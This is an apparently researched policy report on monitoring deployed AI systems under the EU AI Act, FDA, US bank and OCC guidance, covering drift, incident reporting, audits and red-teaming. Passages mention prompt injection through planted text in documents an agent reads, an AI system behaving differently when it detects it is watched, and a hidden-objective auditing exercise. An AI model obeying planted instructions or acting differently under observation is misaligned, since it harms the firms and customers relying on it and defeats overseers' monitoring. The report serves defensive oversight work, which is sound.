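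The Commission is also preparing guidelines, including some on substantial modification, post-market monitoring and the high-risk requirements, according to an undated list on IPEX, a website where EU parliaments exchange information. The original Act required the Commission to issue a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026. The Digital Omnibus replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. Providers will be freer to adapt their plans to their systems, but authorities may find the plans harder to compare. If the Commission publishes the guidance on the deadline, providers of hiring systems will have three months to use it before their duties begin.

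### When the duties apply

The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk requirements because the standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements for Annex III systems, such as hiring models |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices |
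| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

These dates had not changed as of 20 November 2026, when Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advised companies not to expect another extension. The dates are fixed regardless of when the standards are ready.

It is less clear whether Articles 72 and 73, on monitoring and incident reporting, apply yet, because the Digital Omnibus did not postpone the part of the Act that contains them. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists both duties as applying to some Annex I systems since 2 August 2026. That reading is doubtful, because the Omnibus did postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk.

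Older systems may be exempt for much longer. If a provider puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the Act's high-risk rules apply only if the system's design later changes significantly. The exception is the 2030 deadline for public authorities. The provider can also keep selling new copies of the same type and model under the exemption. A hiring model first sold to private employers in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years while drift made it less accurate.

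This exemption gives the provider a reason to avoid major updates, including some that would correct drift. Routine retraining may not count as a significant change in design, but the Act leaves this unclear. Recital 177 equates a significant change with a substantial modification. A provider that never needed a conformity assessment has no approved plan for changes to rely on. An employer that buys such a model before December 2027 could use its contract to require monitoring and retraining.

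## Who monitors, who reports and who can stop a system

A duty to monitor prevents harm only if several people act in turn. Someone has to set a limit for the system's performance in advance, because anyone who sets it after seeing the results can pick one that the system passes. Someone has to observe how the system performs and compare the results with that limit. If the system breaches the limit, someone has to tell a person with the authority to restrict or withdraw it.

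At the University of Michigan, the nurses who complained about the sepsis alerts and the committee that could switch them off were in the same organisation. Many AI systems now involve at least three firms, each with only part of the information and authority.

### When three firms share one system

Suppose a lender buys a credit-scoring product whose provider uses another company's language model to read applicants' bank statements.

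| Firm | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Lender (deployer) | Its own applicants and, months later, which borrowers repaid | Its own use of the product |
| Provider | Its test results and whatever lenders send back | The product, for every lender |
| Model supplier | Requests and answers, as far as privacy terms allow, but no repayments | The model, for every customer |

If the supplier replaces its model and the new one misreads some statements, the requests and answers still look ordinary to the supplier. The provider's last tests used the old model, so they could not have caught the errors. The lender gets evidence of them only once borrowers start to default.

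*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) describes a similar case at a hypothetical hedge fund that trades on news using a model licensed from a vendor. A vendor upgrade could change the fund's returns without setting off any alert, because no single component has broken. As the deployer, the fund may still be held responsible for the result. The paper cites a tribunal that held an airline liable for its chatbot.

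Sharing data between firms can reveal drift that none of them would detect alone. Suppose 20 lenders each have 500 labelled loans, and the model's error rate rises from 5% to 6% at all of them. The Drift Detection Method raises an alarm when the error rate plus its standard deviation reaches a threshold. For a lender with 500 loans, the threshold would be 7.9% and the expected value 7.1%, too low for an alarm. If the provider pooled all 10,000 loans, the threshold would be 5.7% and the expected value 6.2%, enough for an alarm.

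Pooling can also hide a local problem. If errors rose to 12% at one lender and stayed at 5% at the others, the pooled rate would be 5.35%, too low to trigger an alarm, although that lender's own data would easily trigger one. The provider and the lender therefore both need to monitor, and each needs a way to report problems to the other.

The supplier may be best placed to detect hijacking. A lender that receives one bank statement with a planted instruction sees one odd application, while the supplier might see the same text from dozens of customers. But the supplier doesn't know which of the resulting actions were legitimate, and it may have promised its customers not to read their data.

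If the supplier has published the model's parameters for anyone to download, it cannot withdraw the model. Only the firms running the copies can shut them down.

### What practitioners told NIST

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects the difficulties that practitioners report. CAISI published it as NIST AI 800-4 in March 2026, after holding three workshops and reviewing 87 papers. The workshops had 33, 26 and 157 attendees, or 216 in total, although the document also gives a total of over 250. CAISI's staff sorted the participants' comments and excerpts from the papers by theme. The result summarizes expert opinion and doesn't measure how common or harmful the problems are.

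The document divides monitoring into six categories:

- **Functionality:** whether the system still works as intended
- **Operational:** whether its infrastructure provides a consistent service
- **Human factors:** how people interact with it, and whether its outputs are transparent and of good quality
- **Security:** where it is vulnerable to attack and misuse
- **Compliance:** whether it follows laws, standards and guidelines
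- **Large-scale impacts:** its wider effects on people

Drift belongs under functionality and hijacking under security, although Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap.

Participants asked how to tell when drift has made a model stale. They wanted a performance baseline and thresholds that would trigger a review, and they complained that they lacked reliable correct answers to compare outputs with. Some effects also appear only after long observation. One participant asked what happens to drift monitoring when an owner responds to problems more quickly. An owner who corrects a model every time its performance drops will have a record that shows little drift, even if the world is changing fast.

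Security took up a larger share of the literature than of the workshop discussions. The only barrier that Rao and colleagues list specifically for security monitoring is deceptive behaviour, in which an AI system acts differently when it detects that it is being watched. Unlike hijacking, this is a problem with the model itself. A more practical difficulty, listed under information sharing, is that a participant did not know where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to a conventional software vulnerability. A hijacked agent often involves both kinds of problem, because the model follows the planted text and the software then gives it access to the files.

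Firms often do not share information that other firms need. A developer may not know how people use its model unless a deployer monitors that use and reports the results. Activity logs can contain personal data that a firm may not legally share without consent. Other information is a trade secret or could expose its owner to a lawsuit. Participants also saw little incentive to report incidents, and one pointed out that suppliers will build monitoring features only if customers are willing to pay for them.

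The cost of monitoring came up repeatedly, especially for agents on long tasks and when a person has to review outputs. Rao and colleagues cite a prediction that developers may have to accept a slightly weaker or more expensive model to keep agents monitorable. They give no prices, so an organisation could not use the document to decide how much monitoring to buy.

Participants also asked who can act if monitoring finds a problem, which the document leaves as an open question. If a monitoring team doesn't know the answer, the system may keep running even after the team has described a failure in detail.

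### Medical devices: agreeing on changes in advance

Medicine has an outside regulator that can intervene. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many AI models as medical devices before their makers can sell them. A maker that significantly changes a device normally has to submit it again, which discourages retraining.

Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks makers of AI devices to include in the plan a description of the intended changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the maker can release any version that follows it without another submission.

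Suppose a company sells a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The company's plan is to retrain the model every year on images from new scanners, and to release the new version only if it finds at least 90% of the collapsed lungs in a verified test set. Otherwise, hospitals keep the old version. A version that also detects tumours falls outside the plan and needs its own review.

Such a plan sets the limit and the consequence before anyone has a commercial reason to dispute a particular result. However, it covers changes to the device, not changes in the hospitals that use it. If the company never retrains its model, the plan's tests never run, however much the patients change. The EU AI Act's rules on substantial modification have the same gap, so the Act needs a separate duty to monitor.

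In September 2025, the FDA requested public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect drift, which data sources to use and which events should trigger a response. The request imposes no duties, but it raised the practical problem that a maker knows how its device works while the hospital holds the diagnoses. The maker can test for changes in inputs only if the hospital sends them, and can calculate an error rate only if the hospital also sends the diagnoses.

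People disagree about whether medical models should change after approval. With a static model, every hospital uses the version that the FDA reviewed, and an investigator can reproduce an old result. But a static model's performance can decline, as it did in the simulation of paediatric admissions.

Retraining brings the problems described earlier: a model can unlearn warning signs that doctors acted on, and copies retrained on local patients can diverge.

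Which side of the dispute is right depends on whether people are more likely to catch a slow decline in a static model or a bad update to a changing one. The paediatric study suggests that slower updates, which leave time to test each version, may reduce accuracy only slightly. This compromise works less well after a sudden change such as a pandemic, when hospitals may need to withdraw a model before anyone can retrain it.

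### Banks: independent validation

Banks rely more on internal checks. On 17 April 2026, US regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve issued the new text, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. It covers the statistical models banks use for purposes such as lending.

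The guidance's main safeguard is validation, an assessment of whether a model performs as expected and where its limits lie, normally done before the bank first uses the model. The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who have the expertise to judge the model, enough independence to stay objective and enough influence to get it changed. Influence matters because validation can't correct a flawed model if a sales manager can ignore the validator's objections.

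After approval, the bank monitors whether the model still works as the bank's products, clients and markets change, which is a check for drift. It also compares the model's outputs with real outcomes and considers adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding the model if the errors exceed the bank's own thresholds.

The guidance applies equally to models from outside vendors, even if the vendor keeps its code and data secret. This is its most useful part for the lender in the earlier example. The lender can compare predicted defaults with actual ones without seeing inside the product, although it still has to wait for the defaults to occur.

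The guidance sets no enforceable standards and states that banks will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it. Regulators can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced it, also withdrew several older texts, including 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

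A voluntary text may do little about errors that mainly harm customers, such as wrongly blocked payments.

### Banks: generative models and agents

The April guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, on the grounds that both are new and changing quickly. It therefore covers a bank's conventional fraud model but not an agent that reads customers' emails and makes payments.

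In November the OCC published a framework that covers these systems, but only as a resource for its own examiners. The framework directs examiners to consider purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance, according to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”*. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes four illustrative tiers, which tie the strength of controls to a system's autonomy and the damage it could do. A simple agent that can start payments may need stricter controls than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

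The framework covers both kinds of failure. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that it mentions prompt injection and that, under the framework, one-time validation may not be enough when a third party can modify the model. Examiners may also check whether vendors must give notice of important changes and whether the bank has the right to test, restrict or terminate their systems. Those contract terms would give the lender in the earlier example the warning and authority it lacks.

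The OCC also says that a reviewer who is supposed to stop an agent needs the expertise, information, authority and time to reject what it proposes, and that clicking a button to approve everything does not count as oversight. The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* adds that banks should consider keeping records detailed enough to reconstruct an agent's important actions and having procedures to reverse harmful ones.

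None of this creates a new requirement, and the OCC says that banks need not use the framework to assess themselves. The OCC supervises national banks, federal savings associations and the federal branches of foreign banks, so much of the financial sector is outside its authority. Among asset managers, Aldridge and Krawciw examined 75 large US firms that disclosed AI use in regulatory filings and found that only 24 reported a formal policy for governing it. Some of the others may have policies that they did not mention. The same paper cites a LinkedIn poll, open to anyone interested, in which 88% of finance professionals reported having no working governance framework for agents. Because participants selected themselves, the poll is weak evidence about the industry.

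### Does the service respond, or respond correctly?

Separate financial rules deal with disruption. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to manage technology risks, test their systems, report major incidents and control their dependence on suppliers. British regulators require firms to identify their important services and set an "impact tolerance", the most disruption they could accept, for each.

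Shelby (2026) argues in *The AI Resilience Gap* that such rules can miss the ways AI fails. In his example, a lender enters a new market and its credit model becomes steadily less accurate for the new customers, but still scores every application on time. A monitor that checks only whether the service is running would report no problem, and the lender would not breach a tolerance set in hours of downtime. He proposes that firms monitor inputs and the accuracy of predicted risks, and decide in advance how inaccurate a model can become before they treat the service as failed.

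The rules are broader than this criticism suggests, though it is fair about how a firm might apply them. By Shelby's own account, an impact tolerance can concern the extent of a disruption as well as its duration, so a British lender could set one for the number of applicants wrongly refused. DORA's definition of an incident includes harm to the integrity of data as well as their availability, but it also requires the event to compromise the security of a system. A hijacked agent would probably meet that condition, while ordinary drift would not. Shelby illustrates the argument with examples but does not count the failures firms have missed.

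The OCC's framework also notes that an AI system can run normally in a technical sense while taking harmful actions. It suggests limits on how quickly an agent can act and automatic "circuit breakers" that halt it.

Resilience rules also add a plan for operating without the system, which model validation often leaves out. Suppose the lender receives 1,000 applications a day and its staff can assess 100 by hand. Switching off the model creates a backlog of 900 applications a day, so a manager who is only fairly sure that something is wrong will hesitate. A tested second model, or a simple rule for the easiest cases, makes the authority to stop the first model much easier to use. If many lenders depend on the same supplier, they may all need their substitutes on the same day, so Shelby wants firms to map which services depend on each supplier and to rehearse the switch.

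### Incident reports

An incident report can warn other organisations before they suffer the same failure. Medical device makers must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, and the EU AI Act also requires reports of serious incidents. These duties work better for sudden failures with identifiable victims than for slow drift, which may never produce a reportable incident.

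Rao and colleagues report that each voluntary database uses its own criteria, and that what the databases collect depends heavily on news coverage. According to their sources, there is also no central body that receives reports and organises a response to serious flaws.

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, used one such collection, the AI Incident Database, to look for signs that governance was working when systems failed. They began with 1,365 records and kept 480 from 2020–2026 after removing scams, deliberate misuse, misinformation and other cases they considered less relevant. Software searched the reports and database fields for evidence of measures required or recommended by the EU AI Act, the NIST framework and the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. Keywords such as "recall" or "suspension", for instance, counted as evidence that someone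 had withdrawn a system.

A study of 480 incidents found no evidence of the monitoring described in Article 72 of the AI Act in 77.1% of them. Organisations had detected only 24 through their own monitoring. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and court cases brought the rest to light.

| | Detected internally | Detected by outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 24 | 456 |
| At least partly consistent with Article 72 | 21 (87.5%) | 24 (5.3%) |
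| Moderate or high alignment with the NIST framework | 23 (95.8%) | 265 (58.1%) |

The contrast in the Article 72 row is largely a result of the method. The software used how an incident was discovered as part of its evidence of monitoring, so incidents that companies detected themselves were bound to score better. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that companies with good monitoring may be better run in general, and that failures a company finds and fixes quietly may never enter the database.

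The label "non-compliance" is also misleading. Many of the incidents happened before the AI Act existed, and the study did not limit its Article 72 figure to high-risk systems in the EU. Monitoring may also have taken place without appearing in the public record. The researchers had not checked the software's classifications against those of legal experts, a step they leave for future work.

Two details suggest reading the study with further caution. It reports that 99.6% of incidents lacked evidence of a data-protection impact assessment. That figure matches 478 of all 480 incidents, but the study considers the GDPR applicable to only 219. It also uses a part of the NIST framework that concerns third-party risks to test public communication, so it provides little evidence about the point where responsibility passes between firms.

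Someone recalled, suspended or removed the system in 57.5% of the incidents, which may be the most useful finding. If the keyword search is roughly accurate, owners can often stop a system once outsiders have exposed a failure. The sample excludes malicious misuse, so it is weak evidence of whether owners would stop a hijacked agent as readily.

### Outside audits and shared red-teaming

An outside auditor can look for problems that an operator would prefer not to find, but an annual audit is too infrequent to replace monitoring. A fault that is equally likely to begin on any day of the year will have lasted six months on average when the auditor arrives. An auditor can do more good by checking the operator's own monitoring, such as the bank's weekly random samples.

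Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which several teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to the training data, and the team without it failed. An auditor who sees only a deployer's product may be in a similar position if the provider and the model supplier keep their test results private. A company that chooses and pays its auditor can also choose a lenient one. A public report or a regulator's right to inspect the audit would reduce the temptation to do so.

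Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. It makes sense to share red-teaming of agents because text that hijacks one model often works on others, as Gray Swan's competition showed, and few deployers could recruit hundreds of attackers themselves. A shared exercise can also test several suppliers' systems under the same conditions, which helps customers compare them.

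The results still have to reach someone who can act on them. A model supplier can retrain its model, but only the deployer can remove an agent's access to the payroll. If the organisers publish successful attacks at once, they help criminals. If they tell only the suppliers, deployers won't know to tighten permissions in the meantime. A reasonable compromise would be to tell both privately and set a fixed date for publication.

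Red-teaming does little against drift because simulated attacks do not reproduce changes in a hospital's patients. To test for drift, several hospitals could run the same model on recent cases with verified diagnoses and share the error rates. The combined results could reveal a decline in accuracy too small for one hospital to detect.

### Do these measures reduce harm?

None of these sources measures whether a reporting duty, an audit or a model-risk rule reduced the harm from drift or hijacking. Rao and colleagues collected opinions. Mumtaz and colleagues measured visible signs of compliance. Their projection that monitoring could raise consistency with the AI Act from below 10% to above 85% rests on the 24 incidents that companies detected themselves. The US bank regulators cite 15 years of supervisory experience to support their new guidance, but it contains no figures on losses that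 the old guidance prevented.

The evidence is better for some of the actions that institutions can require. Retraining restored accuracy in simulations on hospital records, and filters and narrow permissions reduced hijacking in tests. A rule that makes more organisations take such steps would probably prevent some harm. How much it prevents depends on whether organisations take the steps properly and how many would have taken them without the rule.

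Counting incident reports cannot show whether a monitoring duty reduces faults, because better monitoring also finds more of them. Suppose AI systems in a sector develop 100 serious faults a year and their owners report 20. A new monitoring duty reduces the number of faults to 80, but owners now detect and report 48 of them. Reports have more than doubled, so a critic could conclude that the duty made things worse.

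A regulator could learn more about whether a duty reduces harm by introducing it in stages. For example, it might require monitoring at a randomly chosen half of hospitals a year before the others, then have independent doctors review the same number of patient records in both groups. The doctors would look for missed diagnoses in the same way everywhere, so better detection by the monitoring hospitals would not distort the comparison. The trial would need many hospitals, since serious harm from any one model may be rare.

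Confirmed hijackings are probably too few for a trial of that kind, but an organisation could run a drill. With the owner's permission, testers would plant a harmless instruction, such as a request to add a particular word to a file name, where a working agent will read it. If the agent obeyed, they would record how long it took for someone to notice, for the report to pass between the firms involved, and for an authorised person to suspend the agent.
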